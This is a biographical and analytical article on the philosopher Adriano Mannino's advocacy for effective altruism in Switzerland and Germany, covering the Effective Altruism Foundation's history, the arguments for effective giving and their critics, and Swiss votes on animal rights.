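# Adriano Mannino's public case for effective altruism in Switzerland and Germany

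## Who Adriano Mannino is and where he spoke about effective altruism

Adriano Mannino is a philosopher who helped to found the effective altruism movement in the German-speaking countries and argued for it there during the 2010s, in newspapers, on radio and television and at universities. Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most with limited money and time, and the movement around that project. A follower might compare two health charities by the number of deaths each prevents per thousand francs and give to the better one, or choose a career on the same grounds. In December 2011 the people behind two British organisations, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, voted to call their joint umbrella body the "Centre for Effective Altruism". According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism*, nobody planned for the phrase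 to become the name of a movement. Bauer (2023), in *What is effective altruism?*, divides effective altruists into those who focus on immediate problems and those who focus on the distant future.

In Switzerland and Germany, effective altruism included animals from the start. *Effektiver Altruismus*, the project page of the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung, a German secular-humanist foundation that backed the movement early, defines the aim as improving the lives of as many sentient beings as possible, as fully as possible. Sentient beings can have experiences such as pain or pleasure, so this definition includes battery hens. Caviola, who co-founded the Swiss foundation that Mannino led, prefers to ask how people should use their limited means if they want to achieve as much good as they can, which leaves open whose good counts.

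Mannino studied philosophy and law at the universities of Bern and Zurich. He took his B.A. in Bern, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Adriano Mannino*, and his doctorate at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, at the chair of the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin. Parmenides Foundation's *Adriano Mannino* credits him with a data company and three non-profit organisations that he helped to found and then led, working on AI safety, animal rights and human rights. His advocacy came before most of his academic work, and all the books listed in the Parmenides profile date from 2020 or later, after he had stopped leading the movement.

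Mannino co-founded the Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus (EAS), in English the Effective Altruism Foundation, and was its president. He still held that position in February 2016, when the *EA Newsletter* (2016) briefly mentioned one of his talks. In an undated notice of his departure, the foundation thanked him as "the main creative mind behind many of our activities" and said that the movement in the region would not have grown so fast without him. Farewell notices usually contain generous praise, but the foundation also explained fairly frankly why he left: he had strategic differences with the management, wanted to concentrate on research and writing, and had possible conflicts of interest with new projects he planned to co-found. The notice mentions four years of work. If those years began in 2012, when the foundation says its community building started, he probably left in 2016.

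### The foundation, its projects and its end

The EAS grew out of two associations in Basel, GBS Schweiz (the Swiss chapter of the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung) and Effective Altruism Switzerland. In practice they were hard to tell apart. They funded the same projects, and Effective Altruism Switzerland employed some of the staff mainly because it had obtained tax-deductible status a little sooner and so received several large early donations. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's transparency page, GBS Schweiz transferred its activities and funds to the new foundation in November 2015, and Effective Altruism Switzerland dissolved on 15 December of that year. Material from before that winter may therefore carry the name GBS Schweiz and still belong to the same enterprise.

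The founders wrote their ethics into the charter, which states that the organisation's purpose is to improve the quality of life of as many sentient beings as possible, as extensively as possible, by scientific methods. It then lists evidence-based poverty reduction, the reduction of animal suffering, international cooperation and stability, and a responsible approach to future technologies. This is an odd mixture for a Swiss charity, but the founders bet that the same way of reasoning could support all of these causes.

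The German parent organisation, the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung, gave the new movement an audience. The foundation campaigns for evolutionary humanism and against church privileges, and in 2015 it worked on petitions about blasphemy law and assisted dying. It launched a project called "Effektiver Altruismus" with its Swiss chapter in 2014 and presented it in Berlin on 17 April 2015, during the city's week of foundations, according to Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2015*. At the end of 2017 it handed the project over completely to the EAS.

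By then the EAS and its predecessors had started a whole family of organisations, which the Effective Altruism Foundation describes in its overview of projects:

- The Foundational Research Institute, from 2013, studied how to reduce suffering on the largest scale. It later concentrated on "s-risks", risks of astronomical suffering, especially from advanced AI.
- Sentience Politics, also from 2013, wrote policy papers on animals and took proposals to the ballot. Voters in Basel rejected its initiative for sustainable nutrition by 67% in March 2018, while counterproposals to similar initiatives passed in Zurich and Lucerne with 60% each.
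- Raising for Effective Giving, from 2014, recruited professional poker players as donors, on the theory that people who calculate expected winnings for a living will also see the point of calculating the expected good of a donation. It raised over $14 million on expenses of a little over $500,000.

The foundation also ran a channel for donors in Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands to make tax-deductible gifts to foreign charities, and more than €19 million passed through it between 2014 and 2021. The foundation held conferences in Basel in 2015 and in Berlin in 2016 and 2017. Its most tangible political success was in Zurich, where it launched an initiative in 2016 to raise the city's development aid budget. In November 2019, about 70% of voters accepted a counterproposal that raised the budget from about $3 million to about $8 million a year. The city committed to consulting the research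 on cost-effectiveness when it spends the money. Mannino was still president at the start of 2016, but he had probably been gone for three years by the time of the vote.

The accounts show priorities more clearly than the list of projects does. In 2015 the two associations and the new foundation together spent about 1.1 million Swiss francs, of which 65% went out again as grants, 11.7% went to outreach, which includes public argument, and 6.5% went to the research institute. In 2016 donors gave 372,375 francs for specified purposes, of which only 52,394 went to the institute. The board allocated another 877,918 francs based on donors' preferences and its own view of where the money would do the most good, and it gave half of that to the institute. An organisation that had mostly passed money on to other charities was turning into one that did research on the far future. The direction of this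 shift is clear, but its size is uncertain because the 2015 figures measure spending and the 2016 figures measure the allocation of donations.

Sentience Politics became independent in 2017. In its plans for 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation described itself as a Berlin-based charity with the equivalent of 11 to 16 full-time staff and a special concern for s-risks. During 2018 it gave up community building in the German-speaking area. On 6 March 2020 the research institute, by then in London, became the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the group stopped using the foundation's name in public, partly because people confused it with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that the old name no longer described the work. The Swiss foundation remained as a legal shell and supported the centre, which became independent in late 2021. The Swiss foundation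 has been in formal liquidation since 16 December 2024, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation.

### The public record

Between 2014 and 2019, the EAS counted more than 150 media appearances about itself or effective altruism. The philanthropy researcher von Schnurbein writes in *Effektiver Altruismus als philosophische Ethik und soziale Bewegung* that hardly any recent initiative had caused so much media response and discussion in the non-profit sector. He contrasts this with a 2020 estimate that Germans gave about €11.3 million by the movement's criteria, or roughly one euro in a thousand of the €11.7 billion donation market. Effective altruism in the German-speaking countries was much more a matter of argument than of money in those years, which is a reason to look closely at the arguments.

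Others besides Mannino made these appearances. Caviola introduced effective altruism to students in St. Gallen in 2012, and by 2017 he was lecturing on the dangers of applying it naively. Max Kocher, who coordinated GBS Schweiz, spoke about it in Stuttgart in May 2015. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Review 2017* reports a TEDx talk by Stefan Torges in Frankfurt that year and a seminar for more than 120 scholarship students. The 150 appearances are therefore a team total, which doesn't show how many were Mannino's.

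His own part is easiest to survey in the Parmenides Foundation's profile, under the heading "Selected Essays (Media), Talks, and Features". These are the entries that bear on effective altruism and the neighbouring subjects:

| Outlet or host | Title |
|---|---|
| Neue Zürcher Zeitung, Swiss daily newspaper | *Wie Gutes tun?* (How to do good?) |
| Deutschlandfunk, German public radio | *Mit Spenden die Welt retten* (Saving the world with donations) |
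| Deutschlandfunk | *Unsere Doppelmoral des Fleischessens* (Our double standard on eating meat) |
| Humanistischer Pressedienst, humanist news service | *Warum früher nicht alles besser war …* (Why not everything was better in the past; the full title adds that the world still got much worse and that hope is justified all the same) |
| Telepolis, online magazine of the publisher Heise | *KI – Wer denkt, dass wir im Notfall einfach den Stecker ziehen können, irrt sich* (AI: anyone who thinks we can just pull the plug in an emergency is wrong) |
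| ECO, business programme of the Swiss broadcaster SRF | *Geld verdienen, um es zu verschenken* (Earning money to give it away) |
| Sternstunde Philosophie, SRF's philosophy programme | *Erziehung zur Freiheit oder Optimierung des Menschen?* (Education for freedom or optimisation of human beings?) |
| University of Zurich | *Podium zum Effektiven Altruismus* (Panel on effective altruism) |
| University of Basel | *Effective Altruism for all Sentient Beings* |
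| ETH Zurich, the federal institute of technology | *Wie man mit wissenschaftlichem Denken 10'000 Leben rettet* (How to save 10,000 lives with scientific thinking) |
| Google, in its series of talks | *Effective Altruism* |

None of these entries has a date. The heading also groups essays, which Mannino wrote himself, with talks, which he gave, and features, which may be other people's reports about him. Most of the titles don't show which of the three applies. The Zurich entry is the clearest, because a *Podium* is a panel discussion, where he would have been one speaker among several. The distinction matters for the ECO entry, because a television report on a donor who earns to give (chooses a well-paid job in order to donate a large part of the income) shows media interest in the practice but would be weak evidence of how Mannino himself defended it.

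*Geld verdienen, um es zu verschenken* existed by 2019, because a copy of SRF's *Spende gut, alles gut* printed that year has a link to a piece of that title. The talk in the 2016 newsletter was a comprehensive introduction to effective altruism in German. He had given it "recently", so presumably in the winter of 2015–16. The newsletter item gives no venue, so matching the talk to the one at ETH or any other in the table would be a guess. The media pieces seem to be listed from newest to oldest, since articles on Putin's nuclear threat and the pandemic are at the top and those on donating and AI are further down. If so, the pieces on effective altruism date from before 2020, as one would expect, since he had left the EAS by then.

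The audiences are more certain than the dates. The Neue Zürcher Zeitung, Deutschlandfunk and SRF address the general public, most of whom had probably never heard of effective altruism. Readers of the Humanistischer Pressedienst were closer to Mannino's own circles, since the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung helps to support that service. His listeners at Google and ETH were probably comfortable with numbers.

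Mannino's papers from the same years are better documented, since their publication years and authorship are certain. In 2015 the EAS published *Künstliche Intelligenz: Chancen und Risiken*, a policy paper on the opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence. Mannino had five co-authors, including the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who later sat on the foundation's academic advisory board. The paper commits all six to its conclusions but doesn't show who supplied which argument. Mannino was the sole author of *Humanitarian Intervention in Nature*, an article published in the journal *Relations* in 2015. In 2016 he co-authored two papers for Sentience Politics, one on cultured meat and one on fundamental rights for primates.

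After the EAS, Mannino turned to research in ethics, decision theory and political theory, including the ethics of AI and whether the number of people helped should count morally. During the pandemic he wrote for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, the Süddeutsche Zeitung and other papers. He also published a book on Covid-19 with Nikil Mukerji in 2020 and one in 2021 on triage, or deciding whom to treat first when there is not enough care for everyone. In 2026 he is a postdoctoral fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, and works on AI and the protection of democracy. He also works on this subject at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights, where I2SC announced him as a fellow from September 2025.

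## The case for giving where it helps most, and its critics

The titles of Mannino's essays and talks on giving don't show how he argued, but a project page published by the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung and its Swiss chapter records his circle's argument. The page is unsigned, so it is evidence of how the movement argued while he was active in it, and his own argument may have differed on any of the points below. Replies that name him are also hard to find. The Parmenides profile doesn't list the other members of the Zurich panel, and the critics in this section all write about effective altruism in general.

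### The argument in four steps

The page borrows a thought experiment that the philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972. A man in a 500-euro suit walks past a pond where a child is drowning. He can safely wade in and pull the child out, but he will ruin the suit, and he would otherwise have spent the 500 euros on luxuries. Most people would save the child without hesitating. The page infers that they value a child's life above 500 euros' worth of luxury, and that they would contradict themselves if they judged differently when deciding whether to donate. With the later steps added, the argument runs as follows:

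1. People with an ordinary income in a rich country can prevent great harm at modest cost to themselves.
2. Distance does not weaken the reason to help.
3. Charities differ greatly in how much good they do with the same money.
4. So people should give, and they should give to the charities that do the most good.

In support of the first premise, the page says that someone who gives away 10% of an average income is still among the richest people who have ever lived, and that a donation of 200 euros can protect several hundred children from worm diseases. Von Schnurbein reports a calculation by William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded the movement, in which doubling an income raises wellbeing by about the same amount at every level. An extra $1,000 for someone who lives on $1,000 a year therefore does as much good as an extra $28,000 for someone who earns $28,000, at one twenty-eighth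 of the cost.

The page gives no argument for the second premise and treats the pond and the donation as the same case. Von Schnurbein supplies the reason, explaining that effective altruists give everyone's wellbeing the same weight, whatever their origin, so it can't matter where the child is.

The evidence for the third premise comes mostly from GiveWell, an American organisation that has evaluated charities since 2007. According to the page, such evaluators examined hundreds of charities, found no evidence that many kinds of aid work, and rated some charities several orders of magnitude above others (each order is a factor of ten). Singer's example is a guide dog. Training one in the United States costs about $40,000, which would pay for operations that save the sight of 800 people in Africa.

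The suit example makes saving lives look cheaper than it is. The philosopher Christoph Lumer (2021), in *Wie effizient sollen Altruisten handeln?* (How efficiently should altruists act?), cites GiveWell's estimate that mosquito nets save a life for about $5,500, which is roughly ten suits. Someone who earns 40,000 euros and gives away a tenth for forty years donates 160,000 euros, enough to save about 31 lives at that price, not the hundreds that the page claims an average earner can save. The first premise still holds, since saving 31 lives is an extraordinary amount of good for one person to do.

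### A children's village and mosquito nets

Lumer tested the argument on a charity he supports, a children's village in Guatemala. The village houses and educates street children and children whose families can't look after them, and trains them for jobs. He compared it with the Against Malaria Foundation, one of GiveWell's top recommendations, which distributes insecticide-treated nets in Africa.

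The village spent 776,463 euros on 140 children in 2017, or 5,546 euros each. A child typically stays for twelve years, which comes to 66,552 euros. Lumer then estimates how much the village improves a child's life. He puts wellbeing on a scale from −1 to 1, on which the average in rich countries is 0.142, and takes one year of life at that average as his unit. Without the village, he expects a child to live 52.3 years at 0.0643, the figure for the long-term unemployed in rich countries. With the village, he expects six years at that level and then 66.3 years at 0.142. The two lives are worth 23.7 and 69.0 units, so the village adds 45.3 units.

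For the nets, he assumes a life expectancy of 58 and a wellbeing of 0.120. A third of the people saved are children who would have died at seven on average, and the others would have died at 36. They gain an average of 31.7 years, which comes to 26.8 units.

| | Children's village | Mosquito nets | Village compared with nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per person helped or saved | €66,552 | €5,226 | 12.7 times |
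| Gain per person, utilitarian | 45.3 units | 26.8 units | 1.7 times |
| Cost per unit, utilitarian | €1,468 | €195 | 7.5 times |
| Gain per person, prioritarian | 62.7 units | 45.4 units | 1.4 times |
| Cost per unit, prioritarian | €1,062 | €115 | 9.2 times |

The utilitarian measure adds up wellbeing, while the prioritarian measure gives more weight to gains for people whose lives are worse. Lumer uses the curve V(u) = (19/18)(1 − 19^−u), where u is the wellbeing of a whole life, scaled so that almost everyone falls between 0 and 1. The curve flattens as lives get better. The village lifts a child to a fairly good life, so the upper part of that gain counts for less. Many of the people the nets save would otherwise have lived only seven years, so their extra years count for a lot. This is why the gap grows from 7.5 to 9.2.

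Several of these inputs are guesses. Lumer found no wellbeing data for the poorest Guatemalans, and he extrapolated his assumption that the village adds 20 years to a life from a smaller gap between rich and poor Americans. He also couldn't get GiveWell's full calculation, which he calls unacceptable for an organisation that criticises other charities for lacking transparency. Still, the errors would have to be huge to reverse the ranking. To match the nets, one place in the village would have to produce 341 units, which is more good years than any child can live, so benefits to other people would have to make up the difference.

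Lumer finds the result disconcerting. The village offers a good life to children who had almost no prospect of one. The nets protect people from malaria, but someone who can't afford five or ten dollars for a net is still very poor afterwards. The same standard would also rule out much that most people think worth supporting. By his figures, social assistance in the United States is about 300 times less efficient than the nets, and the arts would get nothing. If time counts as a resource too, an altruist could hardly spare an hour for a neighbour's serious worries.

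He rejects the idea that altruists could settle for a "good enough" option, because that is a reason to give less, not to spend the same money worse. He suspects that the calculations leave things out and that no single scale should govern everything a person does for others, but he doesn't conclude that efficiency is the wrong criterion.

### Symptoms and causes

Critics who distrust the calculations are questioning the third premise. Evaluators can rank only what they can measure, and critics say this favours narrow aid over structural change. Von Schnurbein calls this the most serious charge against effective altruism. He argues that soup kitchens eased poverty in nineteenth-century Europe but economic growth ended it, and that pulling the boy out of the pond isn't enough if nobody teaches him to swim. Work on human rights and stronger institutions takes a long time to show results, so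 it tends to drop out of the ranking.

Even measurable results can be misleading. Deworming became a favourite of the movement after a 2004 study by the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer found large benefits for health and schooling. Von Schnurbein points out that the study took place in a region where worms were unusually common and aggressive, and later studies confirmed the effects only partly or not at all. The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's page relied heavily on deworming and credited it with raising children's later incomes by 23%.

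Lumer thinks the errors favor narrow projects, because calculations tend to miss both the hidden damage these projects do, such as weakening local initiative, and the benefits that broad projects spread thinly over many people. Children who grow up in the village, for example, will give their own children a better start and contribute more to the local economy and politics. He isn't sure that correcting the errors would put the village ahead of the nets, but he expects the gap to shrink considerably. He also concedes that some narrow projects would stay at the top of a corrected list, because some extremely cheap ways of helping remain unfunded.

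The development economist Dina Pomeranz rejected the choice in the July 2016 interview with SRF. She works on structural problems herself, studying tax evasion in developing countries. Nets prevented 450 million cases of malaria and saved 4 million lives between 2000 and 2015, she said, and it would be cynical to refuse someone a net because tax evasion matters more. Healthy, educated people are also better able to improve their institutions. This is a good answer to anyone who would stop handing out nets, but it is less help with the question that the argument for effective giving is supposed to settle, which is which of the two a donor with a hundred francs should fund.

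The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung gives a bolder answer on its page. It recommends "meta-donations", which pay for staff at organisations that tackle the political and economic causes of suffering, and says these may do more than direct aid. This meets the objection but gives up some of the rigour that made the third premise attractive, because it is much harder to establish what a campaigner's salary achieved than to compare villages with and without nets in a trial.

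One reader who commented under the SRF interview was gloomier, writing that acquaintances had built schools and water pipes in Africa and returned six months later to find that people had sold everything. The story is second-hand and proves little about aid as a whole. If it is true, it supports the third premise, because projects that fail completely are a reason to check which ones work. Pomeranz had explained that researchers check this by introducing a project in villages in random order and comparing those that already have it with those still waiting.

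### Giving as economics

Other critics accept the measurements but object to treating a gift as an investment. They dispute the step from the third premise to the conclusion. *Der Effektive Altruismus und die Gabe* (Anzinger 2022), a master's thesis at the University of Hamburg, compares effective altruism with the theory of the gift, which goes back to the French sociologist Marcel Mauss. Anzinger uses discourse analysis, a method for reconstructing the assumptions behind a way of talking, and constructs a dialogue that evaluates each theory from the standpoint of the other.

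Mauss's followers distinguish gifts from exchanges. In an exchange, two people agree on terms and owe each other nothing afterwards. A gift is given without negotiation, leaves the recipient to work out what it means, and can begin a relationship with no fixed end. These theorists blame the spread of economic calculation for many of today's social and ecological crises. Anzinger notes that effective altruism is awkward for them to oppose, because the usual complaint about economic man is that he is selfish. Effective altruists use most of his methods to help others.

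Lumer makes a related complaint more harshly, comparing efficiency-driven donors to locusts that invest in the best opportunity, collect the moral profit and move on without caring how the recipients fare. The recipients usually have no say. He makes an exception for GiveDirectly, also recommended by GiveWell, which gives poor people about $1,000 to use as they see fit.

Pomeranz replied to a mild version of this worry by comparing aid to medicine, where patients want the most effective drug and nobody would limit a doctor to sympathy and comforting words. Von Schnurbein, otherwise critical of the movement, also defends it here, since charities were measuring results and thinking economically long before effective altruism. Neither reply fully answers the theorists of the gift, who care about how giving affects the two people involved. But a donor in Zurich and a family in Malawi have no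 relationship for the calculation to spoil. The objection seems much stronger against someone who calculates what to give friends and neighbours.

### How much, and for whom

Von Schnurbein also objects that the argument demands too much. Many moral traditions recognise supererogatory acts, which are good but go beyond duty. He sees no room for them in effective altruism, because however much a person gives, they are only doing their duty. Lumer disagrees. He thinks the complaint applies to people who believe they must always do whatever is best. But most effective altruists set themselves a budget, often 10% of their income, and apply the principle only to that.

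Lumer describes the practice correctly. The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's page mentions followers who give 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. But the pond argument on the same page is closer to von Schnurbein's reading. If saving one child is worth ruining a suit, saving a second is worth ruining another, and the page contrasts other people's suffering and death with money we don't require for our own needs. Nothing in this reasoning limits giving to 10%. That figure is a convention that makes the demand bearable, and defending it requires a separate reason.

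Followers tend to answer from experience. *Effektive Altruisten* (Leuenberger, 2018), a magazine portrait of three Swiss members, includes the economist Noémie Zurlinden, who gives away about 10% and says she lives simply without having to restrict herself. She thinks forgoing children to donate the money, as some followers do, makes no sense if it makes a person unhappy. The ethicist Stefan Riedener, whom Gull and Nickl interviewed for *Doing Good Effectively*, has pledged 10% for life and talks about finding joy in restraint. Both chose this life, so their contentment is weak evidence of how it would suit other people.

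Lumer challenges the second premise, on distance, in a different way. He argues that donors depend on families, neighbours and states, which also need looking after, and that a state that treated outsiders exactly like its own citizens would undermine the solidarity that holds it together. He therefore proposes separate budgets for humanity, one's country, one's friends and so on, each to be spent efficiently. Distance then affects how much goes into each budget, but charities in the global budget still compete on results, so most of the practical advice still applies.

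### Earning to give

The argument so far concerns money that people already have. Earning to give extends it to the choice of a job, and SRF's ECO programme probably covered the practice on 14 September 2015, to judge by a date printed beside the link to its report. The extension needs premises of its own:

5. A well-paid job lets a person fund more good than they could do by working on a problem directly.
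6. If that person turns the job down, someone else will take it and give less.
7. The job itself does no harm serious enough to count against it.

The software developer Jonas Müller told Leuenberger how he came to accept the fifth premise. He was working for a media-freedom organisation in Sweden when he read a book by Singer, and when his contract ended he took a lucrative job offer from Switzerland. He now gives away 55 to 60% of his salary, partly to the EAS. Meret Schneider, the head of Sentience Politics, said she could have become a stock trader, but that her abilities are more useful in political campaigns. Whether the premise holds depends on the person. The movement's career advice has little to offer a tradesman or a cleaner, and von Schnurbein says the premise can apply only to a fairly small group of high earners.

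The sixth premise addresses the view that a job at an investment bank is morally tainted. If the bank will fill the post anyway, the donor's refusal prevents nothing. By the same reasoning, charity work may be less valuable than it seems, because many people apply for few posts and the runner-up might have done the job just as well.

Critics have attacked the seventh premise hardest. Malik (2023), in *Ineffective Altruism*, quotes MacAskill's promise that by earning as much as possible and giving it to the best causes "we can each save hundreds of lives". The headline of Malik's newspaper column called the idea "morally shaky". By then the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried had badly embarrassed the movement. According to The New Atlantis, he claimed effective altruism as a motive for what turned out to be a multi-billion-dollar fraud. After his sentencing in 2024, the philosophers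 Leif Wenar and Justin Smith-Ruiu attacked the whole movement. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, called their pieces "mighty takedowns", though he also found Richard Pettigrew's criticism of Wenar "rather sensible". These criticisms were all published in English, years after Mannino had left the EAS.

The sixth premise doesn't help in a case like this. A bank with a vacancy will hire somebody, but a founder may build a company that would never have existed otherwise, and then all the harm is additional. Lumer's ranking of duties gives a better answer by putting promises and respect for property before any giving that goes beyond duty, however much good the money would do. Defenders can accept this rule without giving up much, since it still allows jobs like Müller's.

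### Mannino's later work on aggregation

The conclusion also depends on an assumption not stated in the four steps. Judging that one charity does more good than another usually requires adding up benefits across different people, so that helping more of them counts for more. Philosophers call this aggregation.

The pond example doesn't require adding up the gains of different people, because the choice is between one child and one suit. The guide dog example hardly requires it either, because each of the 800 people who would go blind has at least as much at stake as the one person who would get a dog. Lumer's comparison depends on it completely. The village does more good per person than the nets, by 45.3 units to 26.8, but the nets do more good in total because the price of one place in the village, spent on nets, saves almost 13 lives. Someone who compared only what each individual stood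 to gain would probably choose the village.

Mannino's later research deals with this question. The title of his 2021 book on triage translates as "Whom do I save, and if so, how many?", and with six co-authors he criticised the German Ethics Council's statement on triage. Triage raises the problem most sharply, since a doctor who gives one patient a long course of intensive care may have to turn several others away. The Parmenides Foundation also lists three book chapters from 2023, then awaiting publication. One is about whether efficiency conflicts with justice in rationing health care, another is about the distinction between aggregative and non-aggregative variants of altruism, and the third is titled *Kritik des Aggregationismus: Zählt die Anzahl?* (Critique of aggregationism: does the number count?).

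If altruism has a non-aggregative variant, a person can be an altruist without accepting that numbers count, and effective altruists have to defend that premise separately. It is unclear from the titles whether Mannino thinks they can. *Kritik* in German philosophy can mean examination or rejection, so the word alone doesn't show that he gave the premise up. In 2020 he still recommended a "consequence-based approach" in the subtitle of an article on whether to leave the car at home for the climate's sake, but a philosopher can judge acts by their consequences and still doubt that the consequences for different people add up.

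## Which problems come first: poverty, animals and the long-term future

A donor who has found the best malaria charity may still do more good by working on another problem. Cause prioritization means comparing whole problems, such as poverty, factory farming and AI risk, to decide where extra resources do the most good. Many people find the comparison distasteful. When critics ask animal advocates why they don't help humans first, the advocates usually answer that all problems are equally important, so everyone may choose a cause. Animal Ethics' *How do we determine which problems deserve priority?* (2026) questions both that answer and the assumption that humans always come first.

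### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists usually ask how large, neglected and tractable a problem is. To combine the answers in one formula, let S be the total harm, R the money people already spend on the problem each year, and T the percentage of the harm that disappears when spending rises by 1%. An extra sum x then reduces the harm by about S × T × x/R. R accounts for neglectedness, because an extra million francs makes little difference when people already spend a billion.

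The table illustrates the method with made-up figures, for an extra million francs:

| Problem | S (units of harm) | R (francs a year) | T | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease among poor people | 10 million | 1 billion | 0.2 | 2,000 units |
| Factory farming | 100 million | 10 million | 0.01 | 100,000 units |
| A danger to future generations | 10 billion | 10 million | 0.0001 | 100,000 units |

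Disease comes last here even though it is by far the most tractable of the three, but changing the assumptions can easily change the ranking. Factory farming falls to 1,000 units, below disease, if animal suffering matters a hundredth as much as assumed here, and future generations fall to the same score if the guess about them is a hundred times too optimistic. The formula can't resolve the moral disagreement over the first assumption or the empirical disagreement over the second.

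Mannino's reasoning about priorities is on record in only one article, *Humanitarian Intervention in Nature* (Mannino, 2015), where he uses a different scheme. He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "crucial question", one whose answer can radically change what people should do. He asks how bad the lives of wild animals are, whether human intervention would make them better or worse, and how far people have a duty to help at all. The first two questions correspond roughly to scale and tractability. He doesn't use neglectedness as a test, and his question about duty has no counterpart in the usual scheme, which assumes that people should do more good where they can. He doesn't compare wild animals with poverty, so the article doesn't rank causes.

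The same three questions had appeared in shorter form in GBS Schweiz's *Crucial Questions in the Debate about Humanitarian Intervention in Nature* (2014), an unsigned post about an interview with the political philosopher Will Kymlicka. Mannino's article lists that interview as his own, so he probably contributed to the post.

Tobias Baumann, his co-author on two animal policy papers, did apply the usual scheme. In *The Relevance of Wild Animal Suffering*, Baumann (2020) estimates that there are thousands to billions of wild animals for every human, most of them invertebrates, and finds that almost nobody intervenes to help them. Tractability looks low because ecosystems are complex, so he recommends starting with research.

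### Equal interests

The moral argument for including animals comes mainly from Peter Singer, and it rests on the equal consideration of interests. Applied to meat, it runs:

1. Comparable interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them.
2. Pigs, hens and many other animals are sentient and have an interest in avoiding pain.
3. Factory farming sacrifices that interest for the sake of cheaper or tastier food, which matters much less to the people who eat it.
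4. So people should stop supporting factory farming.

The first premise only rules out giving the same pain less weight because a pig feels it, which philosophers call speciesism. It doesn't imply that a pig's life is as valuable as a human's, since a human may have further interests, such as plans and relationships, that a pig lacks.

Mannino addressed this subject on Deutschlandfunk and at the University of Basel, but the titles of those pieces don't show how he argued. The Parmenides Foundation lists a later work, a 2022 German edition of Singer's *All Animals Are Equal* that he translated and discussed with a co-editor. *Schweinesystem* (Ladwig 2015) is one example of a German argument against the double standard from that time. Ladwig writes that people would suffer if they knew that someone was turning their favourite animals into sausage, but that few lose sleep over millions of pigs.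 He quotes a former agriculture minister who thought that pigs were destined to become cutlets.

In the 2015 article, Mannino mostly leaves the case against speciesism to others and asks what follows from it. He argues that if the reason for not hurting an animal is that it would be bad for the animal, there must also be some reason to help it, because going without help is bad for it too. He suggests imagining a drowning piglet in Singer's pond thought experiment. He also argues from fairness that people choosing rules without knowing whose life they would lead would want a duty to help.

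The main objection is that human beings have a special standing. Krebs, in *Anthropologie und Ethik*, bases part of that standing on the fact that only humans guide their actions by moral reasons. Many philosophers, especially Kantians and contractualists, hold that moral reasons also protect only humans. The usual reply is that the ability to act morally explains who has duties, not whom those duties protect. A baby has no duties, but adults still may not hurt it for convenience. This reply is good against anyone who gives animals no weight, but weaker against someone who cares about a pig's pain and still puts humans first, much as Lumer's separate budgets put compatriots first.

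Mannino replies that such critics often reject an argument because its conclusion seems absurd. He wants them to consider that the conclusion may be a "counterintuitive discovery". Moral intuitions favour the status quo, and an ethics that stops putting humans at the centre was bound to overturn old priorities. His reply is reasonable up to a point, but false premises can also lead to strange conclusions, and he doesn't explain how to tell a discovery from a mistake.

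### Two Swiss votes

Swiss voters decided on two proposals from Sentience Politics, the animal organisation that began as an EAS project. One would have added a right to life and to physical and mental integrity for nonhuman primates to the constitution of the canton of Basel-Stadt. The cantonal parliament declared it inadmissible in January 2018. According to Sentience's *Cantonal initiative "Basic rights for primates"*, the cantonal constitutional court disagreed, six members of the parliament's office appealed, and the Federal Supreme Court allowed the vote.

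The Supreme Court also read the proposal narrowly. Kanton Basel-Stadt (2022) explained to voters that the new rights would mainly bind cantonal bodies and municipalities, and that only Basel Zoo and the Lange Erlen animal park kept such primates in the canton, so the dispute was largely about principle. In *Primatismus*, Renninger and Buch (2018) objected that the initiative abandoned classic animal protection, which already covers the welfare and dignity of all animals in Swiss law. In the Neue Zürcher Zeitung interview *Warum soll die Grenze zwischen Mensch und Tier sakrosankt sein* (Fontana 2022), the lawyer Gieri Bolliger answered that rights would end people's unlimited power over chimpanzees.

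On 13 February 2022 voters rejected the initiative by 38,150 to 12,895, with 25.3% in favour. The Regierungsrat des Kantons Basel-Stadt later validated the result in *Abstimmung vom 13. Februar 2022* (2022). Based on the municipal counts in Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Kantonale Abstimmung vom 13. Februar 2022* (2022), support was 27% in the city, 16% in Riehen and 12% in the village of Bettingen.

Mannino's documented contribution is the 2016 policy paper on primate rights, which he wrote with three others. There is no sign that he drafted the initiative or campaigned for it, and he had probably left the EAS more than five years before Basel voted.

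The second proposal, a national one, sought to make the dignity of farm animals a constitutional requirement and to ban factory farming. The Swiss Confederation's *Factory Farming Initiative* gives the counterargument that Swiss animal protection law was already among the strictest in the world. Polls favoured the initiative until about a month before the vote, according to Swissvotes, but 62.9% voted no on 25 September 2022. Basel-Stadt was the only canton in favour, with 55%. The headline finding of gfs.bern's (2022) survey of 3,112 voters was that existing law protects farm animals well enough.

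Mannino is connected to this vote only indirectly, through the EAS. The unnamed animal-rights organisation in his Parmenides profile may well be Sentience Politics, but even if it is, that wouldn't mean he had a role in the proposal.

Within eight months, the same canton rejected rights for primates by three to one and voted to end factory farming. Perhaps its voters want better treatment for animals but not rights. The national result is weaker evidence of what voters think about equal consideration, because a voter who accepts the principle might still believe that Swiss farms respect it.

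### Animals in the wild

Mannino's article looks beyond farms and zoos to animals in the wild. He wrote it as executive director of the Foundational Research Institute, in response to *Zoopolis*, a 2011 book in which Sue Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that wild animals form sovereign communities. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept human intervention against catastrophes such as a meteor impact or a devastating virus, but reject a duty to intervene systematically. Mannino replies that ordinary life is already a catastrophe for most wild animals.

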